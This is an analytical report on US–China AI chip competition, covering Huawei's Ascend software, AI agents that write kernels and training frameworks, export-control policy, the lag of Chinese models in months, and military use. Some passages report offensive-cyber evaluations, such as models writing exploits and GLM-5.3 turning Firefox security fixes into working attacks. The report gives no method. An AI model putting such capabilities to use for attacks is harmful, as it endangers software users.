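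AscendCraft got better results by having a model write each kernel in a simpler language and then translate it into AscendC in stages. About 46 percent of the resulting kernels ran at least as fast as PyTorch's standard versions. By July, the Shenzhen team had an AI agent that repeatedly changed a kernel, checked its output and measured its speed on real Ascend chips. In November, *AscendGYM* (2026) reported that agents had made one 910C kernel 3.3 times as fast and another only 1.2 times as fast.

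He and colleagues also had AI agents write entire training frameworks. An agent starts with an empty folder and a trusted framework to copy. Its program must first reproduce the trusted framework's intermediate results bit for bit. The agent may reorganise the calculation to make it faster only after that, and the researchers check that training still produces an equally good model. This order makes mistakes much easier to locate.

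The agents' framework raised utilisation for the small MiniCPM5 model from 40.2 to 46.4 percent on Ascend and from 48.5 to 50.8 percent on the H100, narrowing the gap between the chips from 8.3 percentage points to 4.4. Ascend gained more, probably because its standard software had left more room for improvement.

The new framework also trained models properly. In a longer run on 32 Ascend devices, the agents' version and the standard one finished with almost identical errors, 1.3227 and 1.3226. The resulting models averaged 38.2 and 38.9 percent on eight benchmarks.

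Most of this work used Claude, an American model, but it doesn't necessarily replace dependence on Nvidia's software with dependence on American AI. The researchers also used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to write a framework for an even smaller model on Ascend, and that framework also beat the standard software.

These experiments are much smaller than a leading developer's training runs, and the agents had a working Ascend framework to imitate. They show that AI can improve and extend Huawei's software, but they don't yet show that it can make a cluster of 100,000 chips reliable. Some faults appear only when thousands of chips run together for weeks, and finding them requires access to such a cluster.

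Nvidia has long gained that kind of experience by working with leading AI companies, which push its chips to their limits and report problems. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, and that their shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to try. But it finds that they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, so Huawei misses some of the demanding use that would improve CANN.

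## Do chip sales slow or speed China's move to its own chips?

Selling China more American chips would probably do little to slow Huawei while the company can sell every AI chip it makes. Sales could slow the development of Chinese software, but the Chinese government limits imports partly to prevent that. Its policy of self-sufficiency in chips dates from at least 2014, eight years before the US restricted AI chip exports. The restrictions gave Chinese companies their own reasons to support the policy, and renewed sales are unlikely to remove those reasons.

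### The argument step by step

The dependence claim is that when Chinese customers buy American chips, Huawei earns less and gets less feedback from users, developers keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA, and Chinese alternatives therefore take longer to mature.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies buy American chips in place of Chinese ones | The Chinese government allows the imports, and the companies could otherwise have bought Chinese chips |
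| Huawei earns less and learns less from its users | Neither the state nor other customers make up for the lost sales |
| Developers keep writing software for CUDA | Companies trust the American supply enough not to prepare an alternative |
| Chinese alternatives mature later | Huawei lacks money and users more than it lacks memory and machines |

The software step can be right even if the first two are wrong. A company that trains its models on H200s will write CUDA code to do it, even if Huawei sells all its own chips to other customers.

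### The case for selling

In December 2025, David Sacks said the administration had calculated that by selling China "lagging" chips, "you can take market share away from Huawei", according to TTNews.

Jensen Huang makes a broader case for selling to China. In October 2025 he called it a mistake for the United States not to take part in the world's second-largest computer market, Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. He added that it would be a horrible outcome for the US if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. He feared that Chinese developers would start optimizing models for Huawei's hardware, which would put American chips at a disadvantage.

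Nvidia profits from this argument. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of spending years boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk", according to Hendrix. But people outside the company have made similar arguments. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting China off from American-designed chips will push it to develop its own more effectively.

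ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, also opposes broad bans on chips but wants to keep the controls on chipmaking equipment. The argument that chip sales keep China dependent on US technology supports this combination more than it supports lifting all the controls, because American chips would compete for Huawei's customers while Huawei still lacked the machines to make better chips. Rhodium Group expected the Trump administration to keep the equipment controls for this reason.

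### Nvidia's 95 percent

Huang often points to Nvidia's past dominance. He told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Nvidia says that share had fallen to zero by November 2025. The zero figure must exclude some of the company's sales in China, since analysts put its share for 2025 at 40 or 55 percent.

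The 95 percent figure also comes from Nvidia. If it is roughly right, it is good evidence that Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips when they could buy them freely. It is much weaker evidence that Nvidia's sales held back Chinese chips, because Huawei released its first Ascend 910 and the CANN software during those years.

An earlier export control also contributed to Nvidia's dominance. According to McGuire, only TSMC made that first chip, the 910A, and production stopped in 2020 when the first Trump administration barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. So in 2022 Chinese customers were choosing between Nvidia and Huawei, which had lost the 910A's only manufacturer.

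### Filling a shortage or taking Huawei's customers

Critics of the sales reply that Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so imported chips fill a shortage and leave its sales unchanged. A simple formula shows when this is true:

Huawei's sales = the smaller of (what Huawei can make) and (Chinese demand − imports)

If demand far exceeds Huawei's output, imports can grow substantially before Huawei loses any sales. Huang put China's data-centre market at $50 billion in 2025, according to TTNews. The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an opinion piece hostile to the controls, says Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

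On those figures, imports would have to exceed $38 billion a year before Huawei lost any sales. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that is between 950,000 and 1.5 million H200s. The threshold would be lower if other Chinese designers' sales were included, and higher if demand has grown since 2025. Bloomberg's analysts expected the H200 to bring in only about $10 billion a year.

Officials who defended the sales said the volume would be too low to matter for the US lead, but so few chips would also take hardly any customers from Huawei. Sales large enough to hurt Huawei would shrink the US lead much more. One million H200s in 2026 would have more than halved the American advantage in new computing power.

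There is good evidence that China is short of AI chips. Kevin Xu, a technology investor, spent nine days meeting leading Chinese AI start-ups in 2026, and all of them said their biggest obstacle was a lack of computing power. His account comes from a New York Times report that Low (2026) reposted in *China Spurns Nvidia AI Chip Trump Says It Has Permission To Buy*. Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand. Around that time, Nvidia was selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, nearly as much as Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for an average quarter, although many of those chips may have stayed outside the mainland.

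Even in a shortage, imports could hurt Huawei by lowering prices. The price of an H200 server in China tripled in a year, and Huawei can presumably charge more for its chips when the alternatives are expensive. If Nvidia sold freely in China, Huawei might sell as many chips but earn less on each, leaving less money for research.

Albergotti reports that Gregory Allen blames Huawei's difficulties on losing access to TSMC's advanced factories. If Allen is right, lost revenue would slow Huawei only a little, because Huawei can't buy what the export controls block. More revenue would let Huawei spend more on developing Chinese replacements for foreign machines and memory, but the state already pays for much of that work.

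### The pull of CUDA

The shortage argument says less about software. Huawei needs demanding users to improve CANN, and it loses them when developers can get Nvidia's chips.

Some Chinese commentators worry about dependence on Nvidia. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of Chinese commentary by Georgetown University student analysts Wang and Delach, cites a July 2025 interview in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The interview warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers and argued that China had to build its own software tools. This is better evidence of dependence than similar statements from Nvidia, since the newspaper has no interest in selling American chips. But the newspaper may have an interest in exaggerating the danger, because the warning helps justify favouring Chinese suppliers.

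Lock-in would matter less if CUDA programs ran on Chinese chips. Rhodium Group reported in 2025 that Huawei was developing software to translate them. Huawei had taken a similar approach with its phone operating system, HarmonyOS. Early versions could run apps written for Google's Android, which gave developers time to write new ones. In 2024 Huawei launched a version that no longer depended on Android. AI developers could likewise write for CUDA now and move later, though chip code written to run fast is harder to translate than a phone app.

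Huang's fear partly came true within weeks of his interview with Patel. DeepSeek released its V4 model in late April 2026 and said for the first time that it had optimised a new system for Huawei's chips. The dependence claim can explain this, since DeepSeek could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips. Political pressure from the Chinese government can also explain it, and that pressure would have existed even if Nvidia had been free to sell.

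### How the Chinese government favours Chinese chips

The Chinese government could steer buyers towards domestic chips well before the H200 decision. According to Rhodium Group, it can restrict foreign technology in critical systems once a Chinese supplier offers a replacement, and can use cybersecurity reviews for the same purpose. Energy-efficiency rules from 2024 barred new installations of Nvidia's H20, although the government may not have enforced them.

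In autumn 2025 the government went further, issuing guidance that data centres built with any state money must use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story. Regulators told projects less than 30 percent complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would decide on projects further along case by case. One private company had to suspend a planned data centre in north-western China before construction began.

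The guidance could affect much of the market. Reuters found that AI data centres had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and most Chinese data centres had received some. Its sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide.

Four days after Trump approved H200 sales to China, Bloomberg reported that China was considering new support for its chip industry worth 200 billion to 500 billion yuan ($28 billion to $70 billion). *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025), the Financial Express version of the story, says officials had not decided the amount or which companies would benefit. The often-quoted $70 billion is the top of the range under discussion.

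In June 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reported a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres using 80 percent Chinese technology. If that share applied to spending, Chinese suppliers could receive about $47 billion of orders a year. Those orders would cover much more than chips, but they are almost four times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue. With orders on that scale, Huawei could lose many private customers to Nvidia and still sell everything it made.

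China's government also limited imports of the H200. Wang and Delach report that early in 2026 it authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 of the chips, but the companies had not yet placed orders. By July, the reported limit for all buyers was under 200,000. If both reports are right, the government cut the allowance by more than half.

Officials were also considering a rule that would require buyers to purchase a quota of Chinese chips with each H200 order. Nvidia's sales would then bring customers to its Chinese competitors instead of keeping China dependent on US chips.

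Private companies would probably have bought far more from Nvidia without these limits. By October, three of them had ordered RTX Pro graphics cards with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. That is nearly three times the AI chip revenue that Huawei reportedly expects for the year. So the first step of the dependence claim failed in 2026 mainly because the Chinese government intervened, not because companies had lost interest in American chips.

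### Was China bargaining for better chips?

Sacks acknowledged the problem four days after Trump's announcement. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, adding that China wanted "semiconductor independence" and had figured out the American strategy. He based this on a news article he had seen that day. The Chinese government had not yet publicly accepted or refused the H200.

His explanation supports half of the dependence claim. If Chinese officials kept the H200 out to protect Huawei, they presumably believed that imports would slow Chinese chips. White House officials made the same point to Albergotti. But the US could not slow Huawei with chips that China would not let in. Chinese officials may also have been wrong about the effect of imports, or may have been more worried about security. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about suspected "back doors" in the H20,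 and Nvidia denied that there were any.

In December 2025, McGuire offered another explanation for China's refusal of certain American chips, such as the H20. He called it "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese companies badly needed computing power. In the Council on Foreign Relations' discussion of the H200, Michael Horowitz added that China might reject that chip too and then ask for Blackwell. These are the experts' own opinions, as the Council takes no position on policy.

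The bargaining explanation fits the order of events for the H20. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the second half of 2025, and in December the US offered a chip more than six times as powerful. This doesn't prove that the government planned the outcome, but the government did learn that refusing a chip could bring a better offer.

The explanation fits 2026 less well. In May, five months after the H200 offer, the New York Times reported that China had not allowed its companies to buy any of the chips. After a summit with Xi Jinping that month, Trump said, "They chose not to. They want to try to develop their own." Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, still thought the Chinese government might be holding out for better chips.

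The government then started admitting a few H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest. Reserving them for training suggests that it was protecting its own industry, although a government might also accept a few chips while waiting for a better offer. The data-centre guidance also suggests protection rather than a negotiating tactic, because it ordered builders to remove chips they had already installed, which is expensive.

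Refusing the chips also did China less harm than it appeared to, because Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. Bernstein expected them to spend $123 billion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, compared with about $1 trillion for American companies. McGuire told the New York Times that this lower spending might ease the pressure on the Chinese government to allow imports.

Bargaining may have been one of the Chinese government's motives throughout, but protecting Chinese chipmakers explains more of what it did in 2026. An offer of Blackwell chips would have been the best test of the two explanations, but the US never made one. If China had let in hundreds of thousands of those chips, McGuire's explanation would look much stronger.

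### Before and after October 2022

Huang and other critics say the controls created the competitors Nvidia now faces. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* also describes China's "whole-of-nation effort" to do without Western chip technology as a response to the controls. But China had been trying to reduce its reliance on foreign chips for years before the controls.

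China's government published national guidelines for developing the chip industry in 2014. *Made in China 2025*, its 2015 industrial plan, called for the country to produce 70 percent of its core components and basic materials domestically by 2025. The five-year plan of March 2021 described self-reliance in science and technology as a strategic support for national development. All three documents predate the US export controls on AI chips.

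The table sets the main Chinese measures beside American ones. The sizes of the three national chip funds come from Fortune (2024).

| Date | American action | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | First chip fund, 138.7 billion yuan |
| 2018 | Near-total ban on selling components to the telecoms company ZTE | |
| 2019 | First restrictions on Huawei | Second chip fund, 204.1 billion yuan |
| 2020 | TSMC barred from supplying Huawei | |
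| October 2022 | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| December 2022 | | Reported plan for over 1 trillion yuan of support |
| February 2024 | H20 sales begin within the rules | |
| May 2024 | | Third chip fund, 344 billion yuan |
| December 2025 | H200 approved | Up to 500 billion yuan of new support under discussion |

The first fund is the clearest evidence that the policy did not begin as a response to controls. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. Funding therefore grew somewhat faster after 2022, which looks like an acceleration of the existing policy. But with only three funds, the faster growth could easily have causes other than the controls.

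The best evidence that the controls caused China to increase state support for its chip industry is a $143 billion plan reported in December 2022. Evertiq's *Faced with US sanctions, China prepares $143 billion chip support package* cites three sources who told Reuters that China was preparing five years of subsidies and tax credits in direct response to American sanctions. Buyers of Chinese chipmaking equipment would get back 20 percent of the cost, according to The Business Standard's *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms*. But the US had also passed a law that August providing $52.7 billion for its own chip industry, and China might have responded to that even without the controls. The reports also described only planned support.

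American chip sales do not seem to have reduced Chinese state support. China raised its first two funds while Nvidia could sell its best chips there, and raised a third fund three months after H20 sales began. It was discussing further support within days of the H200 decision. This is strong evidence against the idea that sales make the government less determined, but it doesn't rule out an effect on private companies.

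Company results show a sharper change after 2022, particularly among toolmakers. The share of equipment that factories bought from Chinese suppliers more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, and Naura's revenue more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. The controls probably contributed a good deal, since factories that can't buy American machines have a reason to try Chinese ones. But the Chinese government also required factories to buy Chinese equipment, and the whole industry was expanding.

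These results are also weak evidence about the effect of selling AI chips. The October 2022 rule restricted chips and chipmaking equipment at the same time, so the dates alone can't show which restriction had which effect. Naura's growth is better evidence that equipment controls help Chinese toolmakers than that banning H200 sales would help Huawei.

The history of Chinese AI chips is similarly mixed, because the controls gave Chinese designers more potential customers but made their chips much harder to produce. Biren designed its BR100 before the October 2022 rule, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips, so it did not need a ban to enter the market. The restrictions then cut Biren off from its manufacturer, TSMC.

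### Can renewed sales restore trust?

The controls probably changed private companies' behaviour more than the government's. Before 2022, officials already wanted self-sufficiency, but Chinese internet companies mostly bought from Nvidia because its chips were better. After the controls, those companies also had to consider whether they would be able to buy Nvidia's next chip. Rhodium Group says the 2022 controls "turbocharged" the drive for self-reliance, and hedging by private companies is the most convincing reason to think so.

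The US stopped sales of the H20 even though the chip complied with its published rules, which gave Chinese companies more reason to doubt that US supply would last. Wang and Delach cite a commentary in Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, which argued that temporarily loosening the controls could not restore the lost trust. A company with that experience may buy every H200 it can get and still prepare to use Huawei's Ascend chips.

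Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations expects the Chinese state to do the same: "It buys today to learn today, with the intention to build tomorrow." On this view, imports help Chinese companies train models and serve customers while Huawei catches up. Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei says he is leading more than 2,000 companies that aim to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. China could import Nvidia chips for a few years without conflicting with that goal.

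Even if cutting off chips sped up China's move to its own, resuming sales may not slow it by the same amount. The US would have to persuade Chinese companies that it would keep selling for years, and Nvidia's halt in November 2026 and the new limits on renting chips abroad made that harder.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could provide a better test than anything so far. If the Chinese government lets them in and Huawei still sells every Ascend at about the same price, the imports will have filled a shortage. If Ascends go unsold or Huawei has to cut prices sharply, Sacks will have been right that American chips can take Huawei's customers.

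## Does a lead in chips become a lead in AI models?

A lead in chips only partly becomes a lead in AI models. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, but in December 2026 the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American one on a broad set of tests. Other estimates from 2026 put Chinese models roughly six to eight months behind in hacking and in a US government evaluation that included unpublished tests. The gap in models is smaller mainly because leading Chinese developers still seem to train on Nvidia chips, concentrate their computing power on a few models, and learn from what American companies have already done. The chip shortage has less effect on China's best models than on how many users, AI agents and experiments the country can support.

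### Measuring the gap in months

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models so that anyone can download and run them, while leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. The best "open-weight" models are Chinese, so estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are also rough estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones.

For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored as high and the release of the open model's weights. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown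 to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon can buy Nvidia's newest chips freely, so good access to chips doesn't guarantee a better model than Moonshot's.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from all the results together:

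chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

By this measure, V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On DeepSeek's own tests, it matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which limits any bias it may have, as an American agency, toward American models.

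Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Models can also rank differently in real use than on tests. At its launch in October, K3.1 Pro ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's main index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But it came 13th on Agent Arena, which rates models on signs of success in more than 17,500 real work sessions (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Three months is therefore probably a low estimate of the lag.

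Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, with earlier closed models. It uses an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits, programs that attack through a software flaw. Part of the 6-7 month gap comes from a single American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced in April 2026 and was around seven months ahead of the trend on this index.

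*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a slightly smaller gap, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The table adds two broader results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Models tested | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including unpublished tests | 8 |
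| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September | Open-weight models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 |

The gap shows no clear trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it was widest, at nearly ten months, with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, and has been about two to three and a half months since then. The 17-benchmark analysis instead finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's own average was three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

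All these estimates rely on models that outsiders could test, so they miss any better models that American companies have not released. Raschka's method counts only publicly available models, so it would have ignored Mythos Preview when Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at writing exploits five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic must have finished training Mythos Preview some time before announcing it. Chinese companies also test their models before releasing them, so the true gap is larger than estimated only by the extra time that American companies wait.

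### Why a large chip lead shrinks to months

The four-year lag applies to Huawei's chips, but for their hardest work Chinese developers can use Nvidia chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. Total computing power is a better starting point, and the US has received about seven times as much of it as China since 2022.

Even a seventh of the American total is enough to train very large models. By a common rule of thumb,

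training operations = 6 × active parameters × fragments of text

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only about 104 billion of them are active, meaning used for each token (a fragment of text), according to 问舟. Training a model that used all 2.8 trillion for every token would take 27 times as much arithmetic. If Moonshot trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is a plausible guess, the run would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 35 percent of its theoretical speed could do that in about nine weeks. China had the equivalent of roughly 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the run would occupy about half a percent of them.

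The calculation leaves out failed runs, experiments and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot used substantially more reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro than for K3. The total computing power used could easily be several times higher, but it would still be small compared with the national supply.

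A few companies can therefore stay close to the frontier if they get enough of China's scarce chips. The Chinese government has helped by reserving imported H200s for training, and the largest companies can outspend the rest. Tencent's capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan (about $11 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times its level a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

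Chinese developers have also learned to get more from each chip. In September 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash outscored the official version of V4 Pro, released a month earlier, with about a third of the parameters and a quarter of the price per token, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). Moonshot replaced some attention layers in K3.1 Pro with sparse ones, which reduces the computing needed to process long texts.

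American companies can use such methods too, especially when DeepSeek publishes them. But shared progress still shortens the lag, because it makes last year's best model cheaper to match. The conversion from computing power to months needs one more term:

lag in months = 12 × log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly growth in computing power × yearly gain in efficiency)

Suppose the US has seven times as much computing power as China, and the computing power used for leading models grows fivefold a year. If methods never improved, China's best models would lag by 14 to 15 months. If better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and both countries learn them at the same time, the lag falls to under nine months. If a Chinese company then concentrates its chips so that an American rival uses only twice as much computing power on its best model,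 the lag falls to about three months. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that China could have far less computing power than the US and still have models only a few months behind.

Catching up also costs less than leading, because a company that reads a rival's research, or sees what its product can do, can skip many of the rival's failed experiments. Epoch AI says DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model with the same score.

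Developers can learn from a rival's model more directly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 fragments of text, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.1 percent of a 30-trillion-fragment training set. That is far too little to replace the main part of training. But a small number of excellent examples could help a good deal in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason through problems or use software.

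Distillation does much more to help a company catch up with existing abilities than to help it develop new ones. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

### What Chinese developers say about chips

Tencent gave the clearest recent evidence of a shortage on 18 November 2026, two days after the US announced its limits on renting chips abroad. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that every Chinese developer now had less access to advanced computing power, whether it rented abroad or built its own data centres. He said training would suffer and Tencent's next model might take longer. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reported that Tencent had been releasing a major version of its Hunyuan model every two months on average.

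Lau was much less worried about inference, which he said Chinese suppliers could fully support. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, added that Chinese chips were generating far more text than the company would have imagined a year earlier. Lau's warning about training is more convincing than this praise, because companies don't like telling investors that a product may be late.

DeepSeek has also acknowledged a shortage of computing power. The company wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. Shan and Patel wrote in October 2026 that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

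DeepSeek's prices suggest that it has trouble meeting demand at peak hours. In July it planned to double what it charged software developers at those hours, according to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026). Electricity companies use similar pricing to spread demand. A company with plenty of chips might do the same, but it would have less need to.

DeepSeek planned to release the official version of V4 Pro in mid-July but released it on 13 August. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its computing capacity at the time. A lack of chips may have caused the delay, but AI companies often miss release dates for other reasons.

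### Users, agents and experiments

A company needs to train its best model only once, but it needs computing power every time someone uses the model. Simple services can need very little. Tencent's assistant for the messaging app WeChat, which runs on a specialised model, has 30 million daily users. Tencent expects that offering the assistant to all 1.4 billion WeChat users would cost less per quarter than its chatbot Yuanbao did earlier in 2026.

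AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, need much more computing power. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on attacking a simulated company network, allowing up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best public American model in seven of ten.

Extra attempts can make up for a weaker model. If each K3 attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so K3 would need 11 or 12 attempts to match one attempt by the American model. Ten trials give only a rough success rate, but the example shows how a lag of a few months can multiply the demand for chips, which China has fewer of. On harder tasks, extra attempts may not help at all. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained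 full control of the target program, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

A company with few chips also has to test fewer research ideas or wait longer for results. A chip shortage matters more as AI systems take over research work. With seven times as much computing power as Chinese companies, American companies could run about seven times as many AI systems doing research, assuming the systems were equally capable. The gap between models could grow if those systems found better training methods and the companies kept them secret, but Chinese developers would get much of the benefit if the methods leaked or other developers soon rediscovered them.

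### Military use

Many military systems need far less computing power than a leading AI company does. A drone that recognises vehicles runs a small model on an onboard chip, and a modest cluster can train that model. A country's large lead in AI chips is therefore weak evidence that it has better drones.

The Chinese military has wanted Nvidia's chips for years, although the documented purchases are small. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies, including Nvidia. In January 2024 Reuters reported, citing tender documents, that military bodies, state research institutes and universities were buying small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. One army unit was looking for three A100s. Public tenders leave out secret purchases and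 computing power that the military gets through contractors, so they can't show its total demand.

Cyber operations depend more on the best models, but even these take few chips to run once trained. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to 问舟. Sixteen H200 chips, split between two servers, have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a military unit could run the model on them. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser before users had received the fixes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cost at about $1,000 per version.

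Export controls can't realistically keep 16 chips out of China. They are more likely to delay the training of a more capable model, or to limit how many copies the military can run at once. Limiting copies would matter if an army wanted thousands of agents to attack or defend networks at the same time. In a war, the Chinese government could presumably take over commercial data centres to run these agents, so chips sold to civilian companies would also add to its military capacity.
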